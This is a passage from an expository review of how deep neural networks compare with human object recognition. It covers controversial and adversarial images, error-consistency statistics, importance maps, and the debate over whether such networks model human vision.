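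The nine models form 36 pairs. The researchers used 20 controversial images for each pair, 720 in all, and added 100 ordinary digits. Thirty people rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten digits, on a five-point scale from 0 to 100%. They could give a high rating to several digits or to none. The researchers then correlated each model's probabilities with each person's ratings, across all images and digits, and averaged the correlations over people.

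When two ordinary discriminative networks disagreed, the images usually looked meaningless to people. One CNN had also been trained to reject images that were not digits, but it still classified these patterns as digits. When a discriminative network disagreed with a generative or reconstructing one, the image nearly always looked to people like the digit that the generative or reconstructing model had assigned to it.

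ABS predicted the ratings best, and the discriminative networks were mostly the worst. The researchers checked some other explanations for ABS's lead. Giving a discriminative model ten separate networks did not make it more like people, and a classifier that used features learned from ImageNet did not outperform ABS. ABS kept its lead when the search began from real digits instead of noise. But on ordinary digits, the discriminative networks predicted people's ratings better than the generative ones.

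The second experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and seven models. Two groups of 30 people each rated 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones. The second group saw new controversial images, and the results were almost identical. The best model overall was JEM-20, a hybrid that learned both to label images and to estimate how likely an image is. One of the discriminative networks had the same architecture, so JEM-20's advantage over it must come from its training or from the 20 steps it takes to refine an image before labelling it.

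Models of the image distribution came first in both experiments, but the evidence is weaker for photographs. On the controversial photographs alone, JEM-20 was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks. It did better than them on ordinary photographs, but a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet did better still. The simpler generative model, which compares an image's pixels directly with those of the training images, came second on digits and last on photographs. The experiments support adding a generative component to a capable network more than they support generative models in general.

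No model fully explained the human ratings. In both experiments, the other participants' average ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did.

### What a controversial image proves

If one network is sure that an image is a 3 and not a 7, and the other is sure of the reverse, people's answers must count against at least one of them and can count against both. The experimenter does not need to know the correct label in advance. In the Zuckerman Institute's 2026 interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte says his group usually finds that all its current models are wrong, though some are clearly less wrong than others.

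A single image may still provide little evidence about which network is better. If half the participants see a 3 and half see a 7, neither network has predicted their answers well, and there is no reason to prefer one. The evidence also comes from one trained copy of each network, and Golan and colleagues point out that other copies may have their own quirks.

Images built to make systems disagree exaggerate the differences between them. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* calls such images a "magnifying glass" and uses the scores to compare models, not to measure in absolute terms how human-like each one is. A network that does badly on controversial images may still match people on nearly all everyday photographs.

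A controversial image also does not identify the feature that caused the split. The search can change every pixel, and it follows any change that raises the score, whichever feature it affects. If people side with B, the experimenter knows that B's answer was more human on this image, but not whether A was misled by a faint texture, a stray stroke or an unnamed pattern. The experimenter could then alter the image as in the previous section. If blurring it changed A's answer from 3 to 7 but did not change B's or people's answers, A was probably relying on fine detail.

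### Adversarial images

Adversarial images are designed to make a network give the wrong label. Some are "fooling" images, patterns that look meaningless to people but a network confidently labels as, say, a bagel. Others are ordinary pictures with a small change that makes a network label a daisy as a jaguar.

Golan and colleagues describe an adversarial image as controversial between a network and the true label. An image that is controversial between two networks must be adversarial for at least one of them, since they cannot both be right. But an adversarial image is not always controversial between the two networks, because it may fool both in the same way.

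People need to judge a controversial image only once, when it is finished, but the designer of an adversarial image has to know the true label throughout the search. The designer usually assumes that a small change to a picture leaves its label the same. After a large change, a daisy might look like a jaguar to people, in which case the network's new label would be correct.

### Whether people can guess the network's label

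In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested whether networks use features that mean nothing to people, as adversarial images seem to show. They told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways and asked them to guess its answers. The images came from several published attacks, none designed with human vision in mind. In the first experiment, people saw fooling images made for AlexNet and chose between its label and a random one. Nearly all participants picked AlexNet's label more often than chance.

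In further experiments, Zhou and Firestone replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, showed all 48 labels at once, or simply asked "What is this?" People still agreed with the network more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and networks share, or can share, some of the features that link an image to a label.

Two years later, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision*, reanalysed the data. Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated how often the participants agreed with it on average:

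| Images | Choices | Chance | Participants above chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, with a random label as the alternative | 2 | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| Fooling images, with the network's second choice | 2 | 50% | 91% | 62% |
| Fooling images, with all labels shown | 48 | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| The same, asking "What is this?" | 48 | 2% | 90% | 10% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 12.5% | 81% | 29% |
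| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 11% | 89% | 16% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 50% | 87% | 73% |
| Altered three-dimensional objects | 2 | 50% | 83% | 60% |

In the two 48-label experiments, participants counted as agreeing with the network if they matched it on at least two of the 48 images. Half of those who matched it on exactly one image also counted. By this rule, about 45% of people who clicked at random would agree with the network. None of the 335 participants matched it on half of the images.

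Both measures are valid. Average agreement of 10% where chance is 2% shows that the images contain something people can use, but also that people usually don't choose the network's label.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were ruling out labels by simple properties such as colour. They offered participants four labels for each of ten of the fooling images. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared a visible property with the image, they chose it 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, one image contained a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, and the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

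The researchers chose the competing labels by eye to make the task hard, so a drop is unsurprising. The comparison with the network is more informative, because the network was over 99% confident in "volcano" with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, including the lamp. The orange curve narrows the options for people, but the network must be using something else in the image to single out the volcano.

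Agreement between people and the network depended as much on the choice of images as on the choice of labels. There were five fooling images per category, and the network was equally confident about all those used. Agreement was well above chance for the images that other people had judged most like the category, and below chance for those judged least like it. It was close to chance for images designed to fool digit-recognition networks. Dujmović and colleagues then generated their own static-like images to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18, and none produced agreement significantly above chance.

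A last experiment used 20 images that ten CNNs labelled confidently and mostly the same way. Pairs of networks agreed more than 90% of the time. When the alternatives again looked similar, a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time, though people agreed with one another more often than that. An image that fools many networks is therefore not much more likely to fool people, which fits the earlier finding that CNNs make very similar errors.

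The two groups also disagree about the role of eyesight. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could decipher attacks that change every pixel by a tiny amount, but they attribute this to the limits of the eye, not to how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same program produced both the images people could guess and the ones they couldn't. They add that networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes, and people can easily see those changes.

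Zhou and Firestone compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one. They note that a network cannot make this distinction because it must always choose a label, and they do not claim that participants recognised the objects. Their experiments test whether the features a network uses suggest the same category to people. People could pass that test without using those features to recognise real objects.

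### Networks trained to resist adversarial images

Adversarial training might bring a network's categories closer to people's, and Golan and colleagues' method can test whether it does. But when they paired two adversarially trained networks, people often could not recognise the resulting images. A network that labels nonsense as an object clearly differs from a person. But it has learned only to tell objects from one another, not from nonsense, so its label for such an image reveals little about where it draws the line between a lion and a dog.

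Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, therefore searched only among pictures that BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, can produce. Their program generates a batch of pictures, measures how much two networks disagree on each, and shifts the search towards those with the most disagreement. It needs only the networks' output probabilities, so it also works on networks whose parameters are secret.

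One study used two CNNs and two vision transformers with adversarial training to make 1,008 images, each designed so that two of the networks would label it differently. The labels came from eight categories, such as lion, race car and container ship. Sixty people took part, and ten judged each image by choosing between the two networks' labels. A person's answer matched the label chosen by most of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. It matched a network's label 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, and no more often on images where all ten people agreed.

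The average agreement with people over the four networks had to be about 50%, because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite labels and each human answer matched exactly one of them. The informative result is that no network stood out. Reznik and colleagues simulated what would have happened if one of the networks had drawn its categories as people do, and that network matched people on 85.5% to 87.9% of answers.

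Networks that were not used to make the images give a better idea of the general gap between networks and people. Seventeen such networks, all adversarially trained, agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks that resisted attacks better did not agree with people more often. Part of the disagreement is therefore specific to the network an image targets, and part is common to all of these networks.

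### Images that divide people

The same technique can produce images on which people disagree with one another. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for images on a network's category boundary, where its answer changes from, say, 3 to 7. In one version, they adjusted images to make a single network give both digits equal probability. In the other, they adjusted images to make two networks favour different digits, as Golan and colleagues had done. A diffusion model kept the results looking like handwriting.

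After exclusions, 246 people gave 116,715 answers to 19,943 of these images. For close to 80% of the images, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits. Wei and colleagues counted an image as dividing people if each of the two digits also got at least 10% of the answers. Each image had only about six answers, so one dissenting answer was enough to meet the 10% threshold, and some of these divisions are probably due to slips.

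Stronger evidence that people differ from one another consistently comes from predicting their answers. Wei and colleagues trained networks further on the whole group's answers, which raised their accuracy in predicting people's answers by about 20%. Training them on one person's answers added about another 5% for that person, and helped for 241 of the 246 people. Random slips cannot explain this second gain because they cannot be predicted.

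Wei and colleagues then used the personal networks to make images meant to make particular pairs among 18 new participants disagree. Pairs disagreed on these images only about 3 percentage points more often than on the earlier ones. When they did disagree, both people gave their predicted answers about 12 points more often than before. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies the approach to facial expressions, with 1,678 images and 66 participants.

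If people differ consistently near a category boundary, they may be weighting features differently, and averaging over participants would hide this.

### Choosing images for rats and people

An experimenter can also contrast two stages of one network. Schnell, Leemans and colleagues (2023), in *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans*, did this with AlexNet to compare 11 rats with 45 people. Both groups learned to choose between two objects shown side by side. The correct one had a concave body with three spheres in a horizontal line, and the other had a convex body with the spheres on a diagonal. The rats answered on a touchscreen and earned sugar pellets.

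The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activity of each of AlexNet's layers to do the same task. They tested 10,000 random pairs of objects, varying in rotation, lighting and other properties, and looked for pairs that the early layers could tell apart and the late layers could not, or the reverse. Because late layers respond to more complex patterns, how well an observer does on each kind of pair suggests how complex the observer's features are.

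Rats were right on 64.84% of the pairs that favoured early layers and 56.47% of those that favoured late layers. People did better on the pairs that favoured late layers. Across all 287 pairs of test images, the correlation between the rats' and people's accuracy was only 0.18, though the data were reliable enough to allow about 0.60. Rats tended to do better on pairs that more closely resembled the training pair in brightness (correlation 0.39) and in individual pixels (0.34). For people, these correlations were −0.12 and 0.12.

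Rats see less sharply than people, which could produce the same pattern. Schnell and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing people the objects very briefly, away from the centre of gaze and followed by a mask. According to *eLife*'s published assessment of the paper, it is still unclear how much of the difference comes from the rats' eyesight. People were also right on 94% of the test images, so they made few errors from which to infer a strategy.

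All of AlexNet's layers together explained only about 10% of the variation in the rats' accuracy across images, compared with 25% of the variation in people's. The later convolutional layers best predicted the rats' accuracy. Schnell and colleagues say that the method does not give a verbal description of the rats' strategy. Based on earlier work, they suspect that the rats compare lighter areas of the picture with darker ones, which new images could test directly.

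## What agreement and disagreement cannot show about features

When researchers compare answers image by image, they may find that two systems fail on the same images even though they use different features, or fail on different images even though they use the same ones. Arithmetic shows how this can happen, and experiments with networks that predict people's judgements suggest that it also happens in practice.

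### Agreement without shared features

Suppose two systems label the same images, one using only shape and the other using only texture. Half the images are clear, and half are degraded by noise that damages both outlines and surface patterns. Each system is right on 95% of the clear images and 45% of the degraded ones, and within each half their errors are unrelated.

Each system's overall accuracy is 0.70. On the clear images their marks match 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 of the time, and on the degraded ones 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505 of the time. So

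observed = (0.905 + 0.505) / 2 = 0.705

expected = 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58

κ = (0.705 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.30

That is close to the 0.331 between two people on the cue-conflict images, but the two systems share no features. They agree because the noise makes the same images hard for both.

When two observers have the same chance of success on each image and otherwise err independently, κ depends on how much that chance varies across the images:

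κ = variance of the chance of success / (p × (1 − p))

Here p is the overall accuracy. In the example, the chance of success is 0.25 above average on half of the images and 0.25 below it on the other half. The variance is therefore 0.0625, and κ is 0.0625 / 0.21 = 0.30. Keeping the overall accuracy at 70% and changing only the gap between the two halves gives these values:

| Accuracy on clear images | Accuracy on degraded images | κ |
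|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.00 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.05 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 45% | 0.30 |
| 100% | 40% | 0.43 |

The formula for κ has no term for features. Two systems that both used shape, with the same accuracies and unrelated lapses, would have the same κ as the shape system and the texture system. An experimenter could raise κ from 0 to 0.43, the human-human ceiling on modelvshuman, just by making the easy images easier and the hard ones harder.

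In this example, calculating κ separately for clear and degraded images, as modelvshuman does for its conditions, solves the problem by giving zero for each half. Ordinary photographs do not come sorted into clear and degraded. Distance shrinks an animal's outline and its fur together, poor light hides both, and a branch in front covers parts of both. The experimenter can compare images matched on size and brightness, but cannot list everything that makes a photograph hard for any observer, so some agreement will usually remain whatever features the two systems use.

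Correlated features can also lead two systems to the same wrong label. A husky resembles a wolf in both outline and fur, so a system that uses outline and a system that uses fur may both label it a wolf. Misclassification agreement would then be high even though the systems use different features.

A person and a network can also give the same correct answer by using different features. *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (Daube, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that recognises horses by a watermark that happened to appear on the horse pictures in its training collection. On watermarked horse pictures, the network gives the same answer as a person who looks at the animal.

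Geirhos and colleagues support the use of error consistency with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that a correlation between two things implies at least an indirect causal link between them. The principle holds for the shape system and the texture system, where the link is image noise that affects both. The correlation therefore shows that something about the images influences both systems, possibly through different features.

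### Disagreement without different features

Suppose every image in a set is equally hard, and two identical observers each get 75% of them right. Their errors come only from internal noise, such as lapses of attention or random variation in nerve signals. The observed overlap is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, which is also the overlap expected by chance, so κ is zero apart from sampling error. The same would happen if one person labelled the whole set twice.

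The claim in *Beyond accuracy* that zero error consistency implies two different strategies holds only if the images themselves cause a good share of the errors. Klein and colleagues point out that this condition typically fails in experiments where people detect or tell apart simple stimuli of constant difficulty.

κ can even be negative when two systems rely on the same feature. Suppose a person and a network both recognise objects by outline alone. The person fails when the object is near the edge of the picture, where eyesight is less sharp, and the network fails when the object is upside down, because its training pictures were all upright. In a set of 1,000 images, 150 show an object near the edge, another 150 show one upside down, and nothing else goes wrong. Each is right on 85% of the images and they never fail together, so the observed overlap is 0.70, the expected overlap is 0.745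 and κ is −0.18.

Geirhos and colleagues interpret a κ below zero as a sign of "inverse strategies". The person and the network do have different strategies here, since they get from the image to the answer differently, but both use the outline. An experimenter might see from the divergent images that the network fails on upside-down objects and wrongly conclude that it ignores outline. Removing the texture from upright pictures would correct this mistake, because the network's accuracy would not change.

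### How much the human-human ceiling settles

Agreement between people partly answers the objection about noise. If people's errors came only from internal noise, two people would agree no more than chance predicts. But their κ on the cue-conflict images was 0.331, so the images must cause much of people's errors. Noise in the participants is therefore a poor explanation for ResNet-50's κ of only 0.068 with them.

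Noise in people's answers does not keep a network below the ceiling either. In the earlier example of clear and degraded images, two people who both label by shape might agree with a κ of 0.30. A network that uses the same strategy without the noise is right on every clear image and wrong on every degraded one. The network and a person are then both right or both wrong on 95% of the clear images and 55% of the degraded ones, or 75% overall, where chance would give 50%. That is a κ of 0.50, so the network agrees with each person more than the two people agree with each other. A network that falls far short of the ceiling must therefore differ from people in some way besides noise, although a difference in accuracy alone can account for some of the shortfall.

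People can agree with each other more than with a network for reasons other than the features they use. Participants have similar eyes and see each picture for the same fraction of a second. These limits don't apply to a network, and they can make people fail on the same images. Firestone described this as the problem of distinguishing performance from competence.

People also may not all use the same features. Daube and colleagues cite earlier work in which two participants behaved alike while using different features. In their own study of faces, the best models predicted a person's answers better than other participants' answers did. Average agreement between pairs of people therefore does not measure a common human strategy.

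Showing each person the same images twice would help separate these explanations. Suppose a person's two sets of answers have a κ of 0.45 with each other, 0.33 with another person's answers and 0.07 with a network's. The shortfall from 1 to 0.45 would reflect noise within the person, and the drop from 0.45 to 0.33 would suggest that people differ consistently from one another. Only the further drop to 0.07 would be attributable to the network. Remembering the pictures could inflate the 0.45.

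### Good predictions from different information

Besides comparing errors, researchers often train a model to predict people's answers. Accurate predictions don't show which features the model uses unless the experimenter controls those features.

Daube and colleagues used a program that generates realistic faces, which let them control three-dimensional shape and surface texture separately. In each of 1,800 trials, 14 people looked at six random faces, picked the one most like a colleague they knew (one of four), and rated the likeness on a six-point scale.

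The researchers trained five networks with the same basic design but different goals on about three million generated faces. Two learned to name the person shown, and one learned to give similar internal responses to pictures of the same face. The other two were autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuild a picture from it. One autoencoder always had to rebuild the face as seen from the front, whatever the original angle.

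The researchers used a linear model to predict a person's ratings from each network's compressed activity. They made the same kind of prediction from each face's true shape settings, from its true texture settings, and from its raw pixels compressed with principal components analysis. They measured how much information each prediction gave about the actual ratings, and how much of that information the prediction from true shape also gave.

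The autoencoder that rebuilt frontal views predicted people's ratings best, followed closely by the other autoencoder. Both did about as well as the true shape settings, and texture did not help. The better a model predicted the ratings, the more its information overlapped with shape. Adding the true shape settings to an autoencoder's activity did not improve its predictions, which suggests that the activity already contained the shape information needed to predict the ratings.

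This is good evidence that people judged likeness by shape, and that the most successful networks also used shape to predict those judgments. The researchers could get this evidence because they knew the shape of every face, which nobody knows for the objects in ordinary photographs.

The result is weaker evidence of how people process shape. The pixel compression, which had learned nothing about recognising faces, predicted people almost as well as the autoencoders and also overlapped heavily with shape. Models that work very differently can therefore depend on the same feature and predict people about equally well. The researchers attribute the better predictions to better shape information, but they base this on a small group of models that also differ in other ways.

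### Explanations that do not agree

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, studied a case in which nobody knew the relevant features in advance. They used 25 people's ratings of how real a set of AI-generated pictures looked. They removed pictures whose prompts had asked for something unrealistic, such as an illustration, which left 1,367 pictures.

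The study used six networks that other researchers had already trained. It froze their parameters and added a small trainable part to each network that predicted ratings from its responses. For each network, the study trained ten copies of this part, each from a different random start and on a different selection of the pictures.

Noise in the ratings limits how well any model can predict them. Correcting the split-half correlation of 0.50 with the Spearman-Brown formula and taking the square root gives a noise ceiling of 0.82. The best two networks reached correlations of 0.62 and 0.63 with people's ratings, close to 80% of the ceiling.

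But people also tended to rate high-quality pictures as more real. The correlation between average ratings of realism and of quality was 0.84, so a network could do well by detecting blur and other flaws. To check for this, the researchers calculated how well each network predicted realism once they had removed what quality could explain:

| Network | Correlation with realism | Correlation with quality | Correlation with realism after removing quality |
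|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

VGG19 predicted realism better than EfficientNetB3 did, but nearly all its success came from information about quality. A researcher choosing between the two by predictive accuracy alone would have picked VGG19, even though it contained almost no information specific to realism.

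Re Depaolini and Hasson then asked which parts of each picture the networks relied on. They made heatmaps, which mark the regions that most affect a network's output, in three ways:

- Grad-CAM measures how strongly the output depends on each filter in a late layer, then marks where those filters respond.
- Pixel masking covers small squares all over the picture, in three sizes, and records how much the predicted rating falls.
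- LIME divides the picture into patches of similar colour and texture, hides random sets of them, and fits a simple formula that estimates each patch's contribution.

Copies of the same network gave similar maps, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 for Grad-CAM and between 0.76 and 0.88 for LIME. Maps from different networks agreed much less. Under pixel masking, their correlations were close to zero on average, except between the two VGG networks (0.35). Using a single network's maps to infer what people notice would therefore have given a stable answer, but one that depended on the network chosen.

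The low agreement has other possible causes. LIME's simple formulas accounted for only about 44% to 60% of the variation in the networks' outputs, so some of the maps are rough. Grad-CAM maps are blurry because they come from a low-resolution layer, which tends to make them look more alike, while pixel masking produces fine, noisy maps that tend to look less alike.

Two networks may also use the same features even if their maps differ. If a whole picture is unnaturally smooth, one network may respond to the smoothness in the sky and another in a face. The stable results within each network are weaker evidence too, because all ten copies had the same frozen part.

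Separate evidence suggests that the networks used partly different information. Averaging the predictions of all 60 copies raised the correlation with people's ratings to 0.73, well above that of any single network. Averaging cancels random errors, but the ten copies of each network already made very similar predictions, so much of the gain probably came from combining networks that used different information.

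The study shows that a network's success at predicting people's answers is weak evidence for the particular explanation the network gives. It does not show how often the same problem occurs in object recognition, because it concerns ratings of realism and its networks learned directly from people's answers.

### Maps of what people find important

A more direct check is to ask people which parts of a picture matter and compare their answers with the parts a network relies on. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) did this for 84 networks in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, using human data from two online games. In each game, one player marked the parts of a photograph that seemed important for recognising the object, and those parts gradually appeared on a blank canvas until a partner could name the object. The partner was another person in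 Clicktionary, which covered 200 images, and the network VGG16 in ClickMe, which covered nearly 200,000. The share of players who clicked on each pixel gave an importance map for the image.

For the networks, the researchers used a gradient map, which shows how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the output. They correlated the human and network maps for each image and divided by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the human players. The highest-scoring network, DenseNet121, reached 38%, a raw correlation of about 0.25. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8% on ImageNet, scored 22%, the same as a BagNet with an accuracy of 63%. People mostly marked parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while networks gave more weight to the surroundings.

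These percentages need a baseline, because people tend to click near the middle of a picture. The researchers averaged all the ClickMe maps into one and compared it with the maps for individual images. Only 42 of the 84 networks did better than this average map, which is the same for every image.

Agreement on location also doesn't show which feature each observer uses. If a person and a network both mark a cat's ear, one may be responding to its outline and the other to its fur. Fel and colleagues recognised that two observers could use the same important region differently, so they ran a second experiment. They showed 199 people photographs with between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels visible and the rest replaced by noise. Participants had 550 ms to decide whether each photograph showed an animal. The researchers plotted accuracy against the share of visible pixels and compared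 people's curve with each network's.

Among networks with ordinary training, BagNet-33 came closest to the human curve of accuracy as a picture fills in. It can use only small patches, so it could not have used the animal's overall outline, which people may well have used. Two observers can therefore gain accuracy at a similar rate even when one cannot use a feature available to the other.

Importance maps have further limits:

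- Players chose deliberately and with time to think, so the maps record what people believe is useful. Their eyes may rely on something else when a picture appears for a fifth of a second.
- In ClickMe, players may have learned to click on whatever helped VGG16, which would make the maps partly a record of that network's features.
- A map can only show cues that have a location. Re Depaolini and Hasson raise this about realism, and it applies equally to overall proportions or the arrangement of parts.
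- The gradient map may describe the network badly. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, judge that heatmap methods do not yet sufficiently explain what networks have learned.

Fel and colleagues also trained four networks to give importance to the regions that people had clicked on, a method they call the neural harmonizer. For a vision transformer, the match with ClickMe rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose too. Its curve in the animal task also became more like people's, although it was not trained for that. This makes the maps more credible, because aligning the network with people on one measure also brought it closer to them on an independent one. But the network may have learned which regions to use without learning to use the same property that people use there, and only tests with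 altered images could settle that.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

*Beyond accuracy* itself describes similar errors as "a necessary, but not a sufficient condition" for similar strategies. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that researchers often forget the second half. They reconstruct a common line of reasoning as follows:

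1. If a model's output correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, the model does what people do.
2. This model's output correlates with human behaviour or brain activity.
3. Therefore this model does what people do.

The argument is valid, but nobody has grounds for its first premise, that if a model's output correlates with people's, the model does what people do. Researchers can defend the converse, that if a model does what people do, its output will correlate with theirs. But inferring from the correlation that the model does what people do is then the fallacy of affirming the consequent. It is like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet, when someone may have washed it.

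They made the comparison between digital and analogue watches mentioned at the start. It illustrates what philosophers call multiple realizability, in which very different mechanisms can carry out the same function.

Guest and Martin also describe a double standard, in which researchers count successes in favour of networks in general but count failures only against the current version. If a match between a model and people showed that the model works as people do, a clear difference in how the two work should count against that conclusion. Adversarial images show such a difference, but researchers usually respond by proposing new training data or a better design.

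Guest and Martin's argument is logically correct, but few scientific conclusions are deductions. Most researchers would say only that agreement makes shared features more likely, and Guest and Martin accept that saying "may" avoids the fallacy, at least in a formal setting. The strength of the evidence then depends on how often the same agreement would occur without shared features.

Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a network does or does not use the same visual features as people. High agreement on ordinary photographs might occur in 90% of cases where the features are the same and 60% of cases where they differ, so observing it would raise the probability of shared features from 50% to 60%. If the images instead vary shape and texture separately, high agreement might occur in 80% of cases with the same features and only 10% of cases with different ones, so observing it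 would raise the probability from 50% to 89%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why moderate agreement on well-chosen images can be stronger evidence of shared features than excellent agreement on photographs.

Conversely, a model that does what people do is guaranteed to agree with them only if the images cause people's errors. The usual evidence for this is a human-human ceiling well above zero.

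### Whether networks are models of human vision

These problems bear on a wider dispute about whether neural networks are good models of human vision. Many vision scientists think they are the best available. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) quotes several, including the developers of CORnet-S, who called CNNs "the leading class of candidate models" for the part of the brain that recognises objects.

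The case for networks is mainly that they can take any photograph and name the object in it, which psychologists' hand-built models cannot, and that their internal activity predicts how brain cells respond to new pictures. Klein and colleagues describe this prediction as perhaps the strongest argument for networks. Storrs and colleagues found that networks of many designs predicted human brain responses about equally well, and concluded that what the networks have in common matters more than how they differ.

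Some defenders, such as Cichy and Kaiser, make the more modest claim that successful prediction is a starting point for forming hypotheses. Others regard networks as a research programme in which each network represents a hypothesis that experiments can refute. On this view, researchers can reasonably change a network after a failure, provided that the new version makes predictions that could also fail. This partly answers the charge of a double standard.

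Bowers and colleagues reply that the evidence comes from the wrong kind of experiment, because most studies show networks and people (or monkeys) a varied set of pictures and score how well one predicts the other, without testing which property of the pictures produces the match. Even when the original experimenters varied one property, as in the modelvshuman data, Brain-Score averages over the conditions, which hides the effect of that property.

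Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by measuring how differently each responds to every pair of images, then correlating the two sets of measurements. Dujmović and colleagues added a small patch of pixels to photographs so that its position indicated the category, and trained a network that learned to classify by the patch. For some choices of position, the network's responses were as similar by this measure to those of cells in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex as the responses of networks trained on ordinary photographs were.

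The resemblance appeared only when the distances between patch positions mirrored the distances between categories in the monkeys' brains. The result therefore shows that a high score can come from an irrelevant feature, but not how often this happens in practice. Bowers and colleagues think it could happen easily, because shape and texture go together in nature, so a network's texture responses might predict the activity of brain cells that respond to shape.

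Brain-Score results may not be stable. One network ranked in the top ten on one test of early visual cortex and outside the top 110 on another test of the same area. The tests of inferior temporal cortex used only three monkeys and two very similar sets of pictures. Untrained networks, which cannot recognise anything, often predict brain activity fairly well.

Bowers and colleagues conclude that networks explain almost none of the findings of experimental psychology. They recommend judging models by controlled experiments, and above all by what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a false model would very probably fail. They would also consider models that cannot process photographs, such as Irving Biederman's theory that people recognise objects from a small stock of simple three-dimensional parts. Such a model cannot label photographs, however, so nobody can calculate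 its κ with people or find the images on which it and people disagree.

Wichmann and Geirhos, who helped develop error consistency, take a position between the two. They distinguish a tool, which scientists use as a means to an end, from a model, which expresses a theory and is itself of scientific interest. Networks are clearly valuable as tools, for example to generate stimuli or to show how much a system could in principle learn from images alone. But as models of how people rapidly recognise objects, they are "promising—but not yet adequate", according to Wichmann and Geirhos.

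Wichmann and Geirhos object to ranking models on a single scale, partly because a model can be good in one respect and poor in another. Neural networks predict well but explain little, because their decisions emerge from millions of connections that nobody can yet summarise. A simple model made of familiar parts, such as edge filters, may explain more while predicting less accurately. Wichmann and Geirhos also acknowledge that there may be no simple model that predicts something as complicated as object recognition well, in which case vision scientists would have to accept models that are hard to understand.

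Participants in this debate disagree more about what a model is for than about the data. A network with a high κ is useful for predicting which photographs people will mislabel, whatever features it relies on. But if the aim is to find out which features people use, the watermark and the pixel patch are serious objections, and even a high κ alone is not enough to answer them.
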